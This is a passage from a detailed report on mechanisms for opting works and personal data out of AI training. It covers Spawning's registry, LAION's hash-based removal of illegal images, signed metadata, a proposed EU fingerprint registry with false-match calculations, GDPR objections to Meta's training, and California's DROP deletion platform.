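The registry has a practical advantage over robots.txt, although Bitkom says it has none. The photographer can't edit the robots.txt file of a site that has copied her portrait, but she could register the copy's address. Bitkom's remaining objection, that a central registry is a single point of failure, is stronger. Bitkom cites reported downtime but gives no dates or durations.

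### If the registry goes offline

Later in 2026, the registry's public site was under maintenance, according to *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in datalicenses.pages.dev's online catalogue of AI data projects. The entry describes the registry as apparently in a "transitional state". The catalogue is dated 14 May, and the latest release of datadiligence it lists is from October 2024.

Lack of revenue may be part of the reason. In 2025 EUIPO reported that Spawning earned nothing from its opt-out service and was developing Source+, a platform where developers could license works for training.

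If a central registry stops responding to queries, every refusal in it can lose its effect on the same day, whereas a site that closes removes only the refusal in its own robots.txt. A developer's software then has to treat each failed query as either a refusal or permission. Treating it as a refusal would halt the download, so a developer in a hurry has good reason to treat it as permission. All 400 million Shutterstock addresses would then count as available, unless the developer also checked Shutterstock's own site for a refusal.

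A saved copy of the registry would preserve the refusals made before it was saved. It would miss later registrations and still exclude artists who had since agreed to a licence. Those who had registered copies of their work hosted on other people's sites would lose the most, because no other record of their refusal exists.

Letting several organisations hold the list could reduce this risk. Spawning could convert each registered address into a hash and publish the hashes with a date. Developers could then hash the addresses in their own datasets and look for matches, even if Spawning no longer existed. EUIPO mentions that Spawning was exploring ways for developers to exclude opted-out material without identifying it. Child-protection organisations already share hash lists for this kind of matching, and LAION used them on its own dataset in 2024.

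### How LAION removed illegal images

On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 working links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and urged everyone who had it to delete or clean their copies. Eight months later, LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.53 billion links.

LAION (2024) says it found the links without opening any of them. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of illegal images they had already identified, along with some hashes of web addresses. LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed in 2023 for detecting swapped pictures.

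| Who supplied the list | Hashes | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The 2,236 links were about one in every 2.6 million in the dataset. LAION thinks more than half were already dead, because these organisations work to get such material taken down. It also removed links to pictures that might expose children's private information, after Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links.

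Most of the links LAION removed were not on any list. For the main version, it removed 65 million links that a classifier rated very likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. For a stricter version, it removed 176 million.

These extra removals made it safer to clean datasets derived from LAION-5B. A laboratory that holds 400 million of the original links, for example, can compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete every link that is no longer there, without downloading any images. The missing links to illegal material are mixed in with millions of harmless ones, so the laboratory can't use the comparison to identify them.

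Artists' opt-outs could spread in the same way. If LAION deleted registered addresses from a new version, holders of older copies could find and delete them too. The number of opt-outs needn't be an obstacle, since there were 80 million in March 2023 and LAION has already removed 65 million links from the main version. But LAION does not list artists' opt-outs among the removals it describes.

### Why the child-protection lists worked better

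The law is probably the main reason. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so a dataset holder who learns of them has to remove them. Stability AI's promise to artists was voluntary, and the consequences of ignoring the registry were much less certain.

The lists also came from organisations whose main work is finding such material, and LAION trusted their judgement. Victims did not have to search the dataset and file claims, and LAION did not have to settle who owned a picture. Hashes helped too, because they identify identical copies of an image at any web address. But they would miss a resized copy, so the method would work less well for a photographer whose portraits other sites have cropped and compressed.

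Even this removal needs repeating, because Re-LAION-5B reflects what the organisations knew in July 2024, and an image identified in August could still be in it. LAION also could not make others update their copies, and it gives no figure for how many did.

Models trained on the old dataset were harder to deal with. The Stanford report recommended that their developers stop distributing them "where feasible". Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could still use it and build new models from it.

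## Fingerprints, embedded metadata and the proposed EU registry

LAION's hash lists could find only exact copies of illegal images. The European Commission is considering a registry that would also catch resized, compressed or lightly edited copies. Rightsholders would register each work's fingerprint with an opt-out, and developers would check the data they collect for matches. In July 2026 the Commission published a study by outside consultants, who judged the idea feasible and recommended a pilot.

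The registry would come closer to a work-based opt-out than robots.txt, Spawning's list of addresses or metadata embedded in a file. But fingerprint matching loose enough to catch most heavily edited copies would also flag millions of unrelated pictures. Ordinary fingerprints also can't match a paraphrase to its original text, or identify a photograph hanging on the wall in another photograph.

### Refusals inside the file

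The photographer can already store her opt-out in the portrait file, using the data mining field in IPTC's photo metadata standard. She can prohibit all AI training or only the training of generative models. The field has no digital signature, so anyone with a metadata editor can change or delete it without leaving a trace.

C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, has designed a signed record called a manifest. When the photographer exports the portrait, her software collects statements about it, computes a hash of the image and signs the package with a private key. If someone changes the image or the statements, verification fails. A companion group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), defines the statement used to refuse AI training.

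The signature reveals tampering but doesn't prevent removal. A site that strips metadata removes both the manifest and the signature, as X and Pinterest did in Spawning's test, and the portrait then looks like one whose maker never objected. If a site resizes the portrait but keeps the manifest, the hash no longer matches, and the developer must decide whether to trust a refusal with a failed signature. C2PA also allows software to recover a lost manifest by looking up a watermark or fingerprint in a database, but someone has to run the database.

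Few people seem to use these signed refusals. Bitkom calls their adoption "statistically non-existent", citing fewer than 50 signed images, but doesn't explain how they were counted. It also puts use of TDMRep, a refusal format developed by French publishers, below 3%.

TDM·AI, a protocol from the company Liccium, instead keeps the refusal outside the file. The photographer computes a fingerprint of the portrait and signs a public statement that links the fingerprint to her refusal. A developer who finds a copy computes its fingerprint and looks for the statement, so stripping the metadata makes no difference. The proposed EU registry would work in much the same way.

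### What the Commission's consultants proposed

In April 2025, the European Commission hired Capgemini España and Visionary Analytics to study whether a central registry of AI opt-outs was feasible. Its contract notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), valued the work at €300,000. The two firms reviewed existing research, interviewed and surveyed interested parties, and held a workshop. They found that current opt-outs are often "insufficiently effective in practice", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. They thought fingerprints would be particularly useful where metadata is missing or unreliable.

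Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how a refusal would get into the registry. The photographer would:

1. Compute a code from the portrait. Free software can do this in her browser, so she doesn't need to upload the picture.
2. Create a registry record containing the code. A publisher could add other identifiers, such as a book's ISBN, and submit records in bulk.
3. Mark the record as refusing text and data mining.

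A developer would compute the same kind of code for each item it obtains and search the registry for matches. Software would do this automatically, because developers told the consultants they needed checks that wouldn't slow down large systems. The consultants also describe a check before crawling, in which the developer skips websites covered by an opt-out. That check uses no fingerprints and resembles robots.txt.

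If the photographer later agrees to a licence, she can change one record in the registry. With embedded metadata, every copy already in circulation would still contain the old refusal. Wolters Kluwer argues that a registry lets her pass on a change instantly to every copy of a file, but the change takes effect only when the developer who holds the copy next checks the registry.

A developer could make later checks easier by keeping the codes. Codes of 256 bits for five billion pictures take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Before training a new model in 2028, the developer could compare all of them with the current registry without downloading or opening any pictures. This would work even if the photographer's site had closed, a situation in which the Apertus filter failed. It would also work for pictures that img2dataset had shrunk and stripped of metadata, as long as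 their codes remained close to those of the originals.

### The International Standard Content Code

The consultants chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which became ISO standard 24138 in 2024. Anyone with a file can compute its code using open-source software. The ISCC combines several shorter codes, and each reacts differently when someone alters the file. Suppose a blog resizes the photographer's portrait, saves it again and gives it a new title:

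| Part of the ISCC | What it describes | Effect on the blog's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | Title and other descriptive information | Changes with the title |
| Semantic-Code | Meaning of the content | Should stay similar |
| Content-Code | The picture, text or sound itself | Stays similar |
| Data-Code | The file's raw bytes | Changes |
| Instance-Code | The exact file, through a cryptographic hash | Changes completely |

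If the blog had only stripped the metadata, the Content-Code would be identical and the Data-Code would probably be similar, because most of the bytes would be the same. The Instance-Code would change completely. A developer can therefore accept a matching Instance-Code as proof of an exact copy and examine other matches more carefully. The Semantic-Code is still experimental, so a registry would mainly rely on the Content-Code to find altered copies.

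### Turning a picture into a fingerprint

A common method of fingerprinting a picture, which the ISCC also uses, has four steps:

1. *Shrink.* The software converts the picture to grey and reduces it to 32 by 32 cells.
2. *Transform.* A calculation called the discrete cosine transform describes the picture as a mixture of patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. The software keeps the 64 numbers for the broadest patterns.
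3. *Threshold.* It finds the median of the 64 numbers and writes 1 for each number above it and 0 for each number below it.
4. *Compare.* To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their codes differ.

In the photograph with four squares, the top squares have brightness 200 and 180, and the bottom squares have 60 and 40. Apart from a scaling factor, the transform gives four numbers: the total brightness (480), the left side minus the right (40), the top minus the bottom (280) and one diagonal minus the other (0). The median is 160. Numbers above it become 1 and numbers below it become 0, so the fingerprint is 1010.

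After compression, the squares have brightness 198, 183, 58 and 43. The four numbers become 482, 30, 280 and 0, which again give 1010. A different picture, bright on the left instead, has 200 and 60 at the top and 180 and 40 at the bottom. Its numbers are 480, 280, 40 and 0, which give 1100. That differs from 1010 in two of the four positions.

### Missed copies and false matches

The registry's operator or the developer has to decide how many bits may differ before two pictures no longer count as the same. Suppose a developer compares five billion images with 100 million registered works, using 64-bit codes. That makes 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs. If every bit were random, the probability that two unrelated codes differ in at most *t* bits would be:

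P = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*t*)] / 2<sup>64</sup>

C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 64 bits. For a tolerance of three bits, the numerator is 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,745. Dividing this by 2<sup>64</sup> (about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) and multiplying by the number of pairs gives about 1,200 false matches. For a tolerance of eight bits, the same calculation gives about 140 million.

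To see what the extra tolerance achieves, suppose, for illustration, that light editing changes each bit of a copy's code with probability 3% and heavier editing does so with probability 10%.

| Method | Expected false matches | Lightly edited copies found | Heavily edited copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of the file | Practically none | 0% | 0% |
| Fingerprint, 0 bits may differ | 0.03 | 14% | 0.1% |
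| Fingerprint, up to 3 bits | 1,200 | 87% | 11% |
| Fingerprint, up to 5 bits | 225,000 | 99% | 37% |
| Fingerprint, up to 8 bits | 140 million | More than 99.9% | 81% |
| Fingerprint, up to 10 bits | 5 billion | More than 99.9% | 95% |

A blocklist of cryptographic hashes misses all 20 lightly edited copies of the photographer's portrait. If fingerprinting software recognises each copy independently, the chance of excluding all of them is about 7% at a tolerance of three bits and more than 99% at eight. At ten bits, an average image in the dataset would match one registered work by accident, so the registry would be nearly useless without a further check.

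The 140 million false matches would affect about 2.7% of the images in the dataset. Losing that many images at random would probably do little harm to a model, since the Apertus developers removed a larger share of their English text. The loss would matter more to people who want their pictures in the dataset and to a developer who has to explain why it excluded them.

Real pictures would produce more false matches than the calculation suggests. The median step sets exactly half of the 64 bits to 1, barring ties, and this alone raises the figure for eight bits from 140 million to about 360 million. Pictures also resemble one another. Many landscapes have a bright sky above dark ground, and many portraits show a head and shoulders against a plain wall. Since a fingerprint mostly records broad areas of light and dark, two portraits by different photographers can have similar codes. False matches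 would be especially common for simple pictures, such as logos and products on a white background.

Longer codes reduce accidental matches because more details have to agree. A developer could use 64-bit codes to find possible matches quickly, then compare 256-bit codes or the pictures themselves. The second check would remove most accidental matches, though two nearly identical photographs of the Eiffel Tower might still be mistaken for the same picture.

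### Who would run the registry

*EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the consultants proposed first testing a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. For example, a photographers' association might register the portrait, and developers would find it through the central tool. The registry would not store works, sell licences or decide who owns a work.

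EUIPO, the EU's intellectual property office, had proposed a similar structure that May. Its "CopyrightView" would connect existing copyright databases instead of replacing them. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* summarises the problem as "multiple databases but no system".

CommonsDB, a pilot registry co-funded by the EU, already uses the ISCC, but it lists works that people may use because they are in the public domain or have an open licence. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) reports that its operators aimed for five million works in 18 months and had more than 6.6 million verified declarations by October 2026. Paul Keller's organisation, Open Future, led the project, and Sebastian Posth represents Liccium, which took part and would benefit if the EU adopted the ISCC.

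CommonsDB is good evidence that people can build and run such a registry with millions of entries. It is weaker evidence that a registry would work for opt-outs, which would involve many more works and more disputes. Shutterstock alone registered far more addresses with Spawning than CommonsDB has entries. CommonsDB also gets records from institutions such as the Europeana Foundation, which works with museums and libraries, while an opt-out registry would have to accept claims from individual artists.

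Keller and Posth conclude that no single database can hold all the records. They want many registries to exchange records through a common protocol, so that a developer can search them as if they were one. EUIPO would certify the registries and run the combined search. Keller and Posth say the Commission's study left open how to govern such a system.

This design would reduce the risk that one company's failure makes every refusal unavailable, as could happen with Spawning's registry. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* says each CommonsDB declaration is dated and digitally signed. If one registry closed, another could keep its declarations and still show who had made them.

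However, the signing key is tied to a web domain, so the problem of expired domains could return. If the photographer signs a refusal through her own domain and later lets it expire, software that looks for her key there may find nothing, or a key that the casino published after buying the domain. The registry would need to save her original key and the date on which it was valid. Registering through an association with a long-lived domain would be safer for her.

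The Commission hasn't committed to building the registry. *European Commission*, a summary from the Greek copyright office (OPI), says the Commission will consider its next steps in light of the study and EUIPO's work. Creative Commons called for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs in October 2026. The UK government considered a "do not train" registry in its 2024 plans for AI and copyright, but Pinsent Masons reports that it has shelved those plans. Respondents to the UK consultation had objected that opting out would burden creators too much.

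### Cost and accuracy

The study includes indicative cost scenarios. STM, an association of academic publishers, writes in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and maintain. Bitkom similarly objects that TDM·AI requires a lot of computing power to compare fingerprints across the web.

The comparison itself need not take long. At a billion pairs a second, one processor core would need about 16 years to check all 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> pairs, but software can skip most of them by dividing each 64-bit code into four 16-bit blocks. Two codes that differ in at most three bits must match in at least one block, so the software only has to compare codes that share a block. With random codes, that leaves about 6,100 registered works per image instead of 100 million, and one core could finish in under nine hours.

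The shortcut works less well at a tolerance of eight bits because the blocks must be much shorter. The job would then take one core about a year, or 1,000 cores about nine hours. Real pictures would take longer because their codes cluster. Developers would also have to compute the fingerprints, but they already open every picture they use for training.

Staff could cost more than computing. Suppose one in 100 registrations needs five minutes of human review because the claim looks doubtful or someone disputes it. Registering 100 million works would then require about 83,000 hours of review for a million cases, or a year's work for 50 people. The share that needs review could be much lower for publishers with good records and much higher for pictures that have circulated online for years.

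Bitkom also calls the ISCC's method outdated and prone to collisions, which are accidental matches between different works. Small error rates do add up at this scale, as the 140 million false matches show, but the objection is much weaker against a system that uses a strict tolerance or a second check. Bitkom's other complaint, that nobody has clearly defined when two works count as equivalent, is harder to answer. If one developer allows three differing bits and another allows eight, one could train on a registered portrait that the other excludes. The registry would need to set a common tolerance for each type of work and publish its error rates.

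### Ownership and compliance

Technology companies also object that a signature identifies the signer but not the owner of the work. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026) makes this argument about C2PA and CAWG on behalf of CCIA, an industry association whose members include large AI developers. For example, a camera's signature doesn't show that a photo agency owns the rights. When the photographer sells her rights, copies with the old statement still circulate alongside copies with a new one.

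A registry solves the second problem, because the new owner can update one record, but not the first. Two people could register the same portrait, one refusing training and the other allowing it, and registration would not settle whose choice applies. The registry would need at least a way to flag the dispute and a rule for what developers should do in the meantime.

False claims would also have wider effects than in Spawning's registry. If someone registered the address of one copy of the Mona Lisa there, developers would skip only that address, whereas registering its fingerprint would make them skip matching copies everywhere. CommonsDB could help in this case, since a registry could reject an opt-out for any work listed there as public domain. It wouldn't settle a dispute between two living photographers who both say they took the same picture.

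Checking owners' identities could also put some of them at risk. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, C2PA deliberately left out identity features because human rights groups warned that they would endanger journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents. A public registry that named the owner of every photograph could expose the same people. If an association could register works for its members, someone could still verify a claim while the member's name stayed out of the public record.

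CCIA's project favors improving robots.txt through the IETF over requiring developers to read metadata in individual files. It points out that platforms strip the metadata, anyone can alter it, and copies of one file can contain conflicting statements. These are good reasons not to depend on embedded refusals, but they also strengthen the case for a registry. A better robots.txt still wouldn't let the photographer refuse training for copies on the other 20 sites.

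Supporters of the registry mostly present it as an addition to existing tools. Wolters Kluwer accepts that it is no "silver bullet" and that refusals attached to websites or files will sometimes be more practical. Using both makes sense. A newspaper can cover a million articles on its own site with three lines in robots.txt and use the registry for the articles that other sites republish. A photographer whose work mostly appears on social media would depend on the registry much more.

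STM also argues that a registry wouldn't establish whether AI companies comply. A fingerprint might make some violations easier to detect, because a researcher could search a published dataset for registered works. But most developers keep their training data private, and nobody can run that search without access to the data or its codes. The registry could log each developer's queries, which would show whether the developer had asked about an item but not whether it had then removed the item.

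The registry's effect would also depend on whether organisations that supply data to many developers used it. Thom Vaughan, the Common Crawl engineer who wrote about CommonsDB, thought a federated opt-out registry based on the ISCC could be useful, but he didn't say in his post whether Common Crawl would check one. If Common Crawl published ISCCs for the pages in its archive, developers could check old crawls against new opt-outs without each having to compute the codes.

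### Paraphrases and pictures within pictures

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, argues that no scheme can reliably opt a work out of training everywhere it appears. Fingerprints come closest, but they fail when the work is only part of something else or someone has expressed it differently.

Suppose a café hangs a print of the photographer's portrait on its wall, and a customer posts a picture of the room. The portrait takes up a tenth of the picture, so when the software shrinks the picture to 1,024 cells, the portrait occupies about 100 of them, and the tables, windows and people determine most of the fingerprint. That fingerprint would probably differ from the original portrait's in about 32 of 64 bits, as an unrelated picture's would, so any tolerance loose enough to catch the copy would also match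 unrelated pictures.

The software could instead fingerprint, say, 100 parts of each picture separately. This would give it a better chance of isolating the portrait but require 100 times as many comparisons. The expected number of false matches would rise from 1,200 to about 120,000 at a tolerance of three bits, and from 140 million to 14 billion at eight bits. A developer would also have to decide whether to exclude someone else's photograph of a café because it has a small portrait in the background.

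Text fingerprints have a similar problem. They are typically based on short overlapping runs of letters, perhaps 13 at a time. Suppose a website copies the photographer's essay but replaces every tenth word. If words average five letters, each replacement changes 17 of the roughly 50 runs in every ten words, or about a third. With a common method called MinHash, the two 64-bit fingerprints would differ in about 16 bits, twice the tolerance that produced 140 million false matches for pictures. A full paraphrase would leave hardly any runs intact, so its fingerprint would look unrelated to the original's.

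A Semantic-Code might recognise the paraphrase, but it could also match two reporters' independent accounts of the same election. Copyright generally protects how an author expresses facts and ideas, not the facts and ideas themselves, so many such matches would not legally be copies. A translation of the essay is a harder case, because it may need the author's permission even though it shares almost no words with the original.

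A registry would do much better with copies that keep the original wording. Fingerprints of whole articles could catch the republished newspaper articles that Fan and colleagues' filter missed. These fingerprints would usually miss a blog post that quotes two paragraphs, unless the newspaper registered each paragraph separately.

Newton-Rex is therefore right if a reliable opt-out must cover every form a work can take. A registry that finds 87% of lightly edited copies gives the photographer only a limited guarantee, because one missed copy can be enough to put the portrait in a dataset. A newspaper with a million republished articles has more to gain, because the same rate would remove about 870,000 of them, including copies on sites whose robots.txt it can't edit.

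## Personal data: Meta's objection form and California's deletion platform

The proposed EU registry is for copyright holders. The man in the photographer's portrait doesn't hold the copyright, so he couldn't register a refusal there. He would have to rely on data protection law, which covers information about him regardless of who created it. Suppose his name is Jonas Weber and he lives in Berlin.

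EU law lets Jonas object to any organisation that trains AI on his data without his consent, even if the data is public. California residents can use a single platform to send a deletion request to more than 650 companies, which must keep checking the request against new data. But the platform only covers companies that trade in personal data, and public information is exempt. Under either law, a request lasts only if the company can recognise the person when their data turns up again.

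### Objection and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. A company that trains AI on public posts often relies on *legitimate interest*, which lets it use the data without asking first, provided people's interests don't outweigh the company's.

Article 21 gives Jonas a right to object to such use at any time, for reasons relating to his own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If he objects to direct marketing, he does not need to give reasons, and the company must always stop.

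Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain cases, such as after a successful objection. CNIL gives another example, where someone points out that a dataset contains sensitive information about them that the holder had no legal ground to use. The holder normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

Two further duties can extend an erasure to other holders. Article 19 requires the company to report the erasure to everyone to whom it disclosed the data. If the company made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the technology and the cost, to notify others using the data of Jonas's request that they erase their links and copies.

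Suppose a research group sends a dataset containing Jonas's portrait to one laboratory and also posts it online, where a hundred strangers download it. Article 19 clearly covers the laboratory. For the strangers, Article 17(2) may require only a notice on the download page. Article 19 applies to erasures but not to objections on their own, so Jonas should request erasure as well as object.

### Meta's objection form

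In March 2024, Meta told its lead EU regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan that June after the DPC raised concerns, and started training on 27 May 2025.

Users could object through a form in their settings, and they could leave its field for reasons blank, according to heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data*. That made the form easier to use than Article 21 requires. In its statement on Meta AI, the DPC (2025) lists other improvements that Meta made at its request, including notices to all users, a longer notice period and a form that worked inside the apps. Users could also switch their old posts to private, which kept those posts out of the training.

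heise online gives the deadline as 26 May, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives 27 May. Either way, the deadline was a practical one, because the right to object doesn't expire. If Jonas objected in July 2025, Meta would still have to consider his objection before using his posts again, but it might already have trained a model on them.

The DPC's statement doesn't address whether one objection covers later models. Under Article 21 it probably should, since the article concerns the use of a person's data for a purpose and doesn't mention particular models. If Meta trains a new model in 2027 for the same purpose, it would be hard to justify treating a 2025 objection as expired. Meta could easily apply the objection by storing it with Jonas's account and checking it whenever it assembles training data. That might fail if he closes the account and opens another. Outsiders also can't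 see whether Meta makes the check.

Other people's posts are a bigger gap. The DPC says the form lets people object to the use of "their public posts". Suppose Jonas objects, and his friend Petra then posts a public photo with the caption "Jonas Weber at our wedding". The photo and caption are personal data about Jonas, so he has rights over them. But the post is on Petra's account, and she hasn't objected, so Meta would have to recognise Jonas's name or face to exclude it.

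The DPC says Meta also removes identifying details and filters its datasets, which might take Jonas's name out of the caption, but the DPC doesn't say how well this works. Jonas could send Meta a separate request about that post or ask Petra to make it private. He would have to do this for every such post, and he may never see most of them.

### The Cologne ruling and its critics

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began, but the court refused on 23 May 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* reports that the case was expedited and that the court's preliminary review found no breach of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very large platforms. The court's reasoning also allows training on sensitive information that users have shared on the networks, such as health data, according to heise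 online's *Cologne ruling*. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

The privacy organisation noyb had announced a cease-and-desist letter to Meta on 14 May, according to a timeline by CR-online (2025). noyb mainly objected that Meta left users to opt out instead of asking for their consent. In August, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig rejected another request for an injunction because it saw no urgency, so it didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

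The DPC welcomed Meta's changes but required a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards were working. Some commentators took its statement as approval, but it was more cautious than that. ICLE's *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data* reads the statement as implying that the DPC didn't object, which seems fair.

The Cologne ruling is reasonable evidence that an opt-out can be enough under EU law, at least for public posts and when users are notified. The court ruled four days before training started, so its decision doesn't show whether Meta applies the objections correctly.

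### Why a company may keep the name of someone it has erased

To keep Jonas's data out of later crawls, a developer has to store his name or another identifier on a suppression list, which seems to contradict the erasure.

The GDPR avoids the contradiction because the right to erasure doesn't apply to data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation, and respecting an objection is such an obligation. The company may therefore keep a minimal entry for Jonas on its list. CNIL adds that if someone gives a company details to help it find them, the company may use those details only to handle that person's rights.

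CNIL says in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* that a developer may need to let people object in advance, without giving reasons, in order to rely on legitimate interest. A developer that offers this may process data to identify those who object. Where the advance objection is required, the suppression list is part of what makes the training lawful.

CNIL is more cautious about lists that control what a finished system can produce. It recommends general rules against revealing personal data, and treats a blacklist of people who have objected as a fallback. A blacklist can reveal who is on it. For example, if a chatbot answers questions about every member of a town council except one, users can guess that this member objected.

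### CNIL's advice on retraining

CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to apply an objection or erasure request to a model, if the law treats the model itself as containing personal data. The developer corrects the dataset and then retrains the model. It can do this periodically, so that one training run covers many requests, and filter the system's output in the meantime. Afterwards it should supply the new version to its users, by contract if necessary, and encourage them to delete the old one.

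If a developer retrains every January and Jonas objects in February, his data could stay in the model for 11 months, with only a filter to hide it. It would stay in use longer if customers kept using the old version.

A developer can refuse to retrain if the cost would be disproportionate. CNIL's example is a public figure who asks a company to erase them from a large language model that correctly describes their role. But the cost of retraining doesn't justify keeping the person's data in the dataset for the next model, which the developer will have to train anyway.

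It is easier to act before training begins. CNIL's *Informing data subjects* recommends that, for particularly sensitive data, developers leave a reasonable gap between telling people about a dataset and training on it. Meta's users had about six weeks between its announcement on 14 April and the start of training, although some had already received notices in 2024.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

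In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would also have given people an unconditional right to object, so a company could no longer refuse by citing its own compelling grounds.

EU member states opposed the article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026 (Agence Europe, 2026). The EU's data protection bodies had supported it in February, provided it came with safeguards. According to the law firm Noerr, the member states would keep only a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no rights of its own.

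If that position prevails, companies can still argue that they have a legitimate interest, as Meta did, and Jonas keeps the weaker right to object that he already has. Dropping the article may therefore leave objectors worse off, although many of its critics wanted to protect them.

ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that a right to object is "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model. But an unconditional right would have made it harder to refuse an objection to using the data in the next model.

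### How California's platform matches a request

California's Delete Act applies to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to residents in January 2026. Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

Suppose a Californian, Lucía Ortiz-Vega, wants brokers to delete her data. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* and its consumer guidance describe the steps:

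1. A separate state system confirms that she lives in California.
2. She enters details such as her name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number. DROP immediately converts them into hashes.
3. Each broker downloads lists of hashes at least once every 45 days. There are six lists, including one for email addresses, one for phone numbers and one that combines name, date of birth and ZIP code. The broker must use every list it needs to find the people in its records.
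4. The broker puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches.
5. If it finds her, it deletes the information it holds about her, including guesses such as her likely income, and tells its contractors to do the same. Some data is exempt.
6. It reports the result to DROP, where she can look it up.

The common format matters because two hashes match only if the original data was identical. Under the platform's regulations, CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, a broker converts Lucía's name to "lucia" and "ortizvega", her birthday to 19880304 and her phone number to its last ten digits. For the combined list, it hashes the first name, last name, birthday and ZIP code separately, joins the four hashes and hashes the result. A broker will therefore find her even if its records list her as "Lucía Ortiz Vega".

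Hashing hides some of these details less well than it seems to. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and brokers know which hashing method DROP uses. If that method is fast, a computer testing a billion numbers a second could recover every phone number on the list in ten seconds. The regulations forbid brokers to sell the lists or use them for anything else, so Lucía's protection depends partly on brokers following that rule.

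### One request through two cycles

Suppose Lucía submits her request on 10 August 2026, and two brokers made their first downloads on 1 August. Each waits as long as the rules allow:

| Date | Broker with a profile under her email address | Broker with nothing about her |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Downloads her request | Downloads her request |
| By 28 October | Deletes the profile, keeps enough to recognise her address and reports "record deleted" | Saves the hash of her address and reports "record not found" |
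| 28 October | Downloads new requests only, so hers isn't among them | The same |
| 10 November | Buys a shop's customer list that includes her address, finds the match and deletes her entry | The same |
| By 11 December | Has nothing new to report | Changes her status to "record deleted" |

Lucía may wait 79 days to learn the result of the first cycle, but she never has to ask again. The broker that had no data about her must also keep her request. Otherwise, the request would only work against companies that already had her data on the day they checked.

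The broker downloads new requests every 45 days and relies on its own suppression list to keep honoring old ones. If it loses that list, the next download won't restore Lucía's request. The broker would have to ask CalPrivacy in writing for the complete list, which the regulations allow.

The rule also restricts sales more tightly than collection. A broker must check new records before it sells or shares them, so it may briefly hold Lucía's data again. It may also leave her data in backups until it restores or uses the backups.

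### Penalties and results so far

A broker that misses a download can be fined $200 per consumer per day. With 600,000 people on the platform, one day's delay could in theory cost $120 million.

The penalties so far look much smaller. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists failure to register as a focus of enforcement. In one such case, a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 and honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Brokers have only had to process requests since August, so these penalties are weak evidence of how CalPrivacy will treat brokers that ignore requests.

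People have signed up quickly. At the beginning of October, DROP had more than 550,000 users. Brokers had reported deletions for 99% of them, and 70% had deletions reported by at least 100 brokers (CalPrivacy, *DROP FAQ*, 2026). By 24 November, DROP had more than 600,000 users, about 1.5% of the state's population, with an average of over 200 deletions each (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026).

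Those figures imply more than 120 million deletions, all reported by the brokers. In *The Fine Print*, Tobin (2026) points out that a broker can accurately report "record deleted" while keeping exempt data and backups. He also warns against assuming that 200 deletions means 200 companies. Tobin writes for Sirveil, a company with a privacy app, but his argument follows from the regulations.

Independent audits begin in 2028 and recur every three years. Tobin suggests that auditors compare a sample of reported deletions with what the brokers hold. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked for volunteers in June to help test whether brokers comply.

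Even without audits, the broker reports show that the system works at a basic level, because hundreds of companies download the same requests and find matching people. The reports are weaker evidence that deletions last, since most brokers have been through only two or three cycles.

### What a California request misses

DROP affects AI training mainly by reducing what brokers can sell to developers. Brokers must now disclose whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. But a developer could get Lucía's data in several other ways:

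| How the developer gets her data | Effect of her DROP request |
|---|---|
| Buys it from a registered broker in 2027 | The broker should have nothing left to sell, apart from exempt data |
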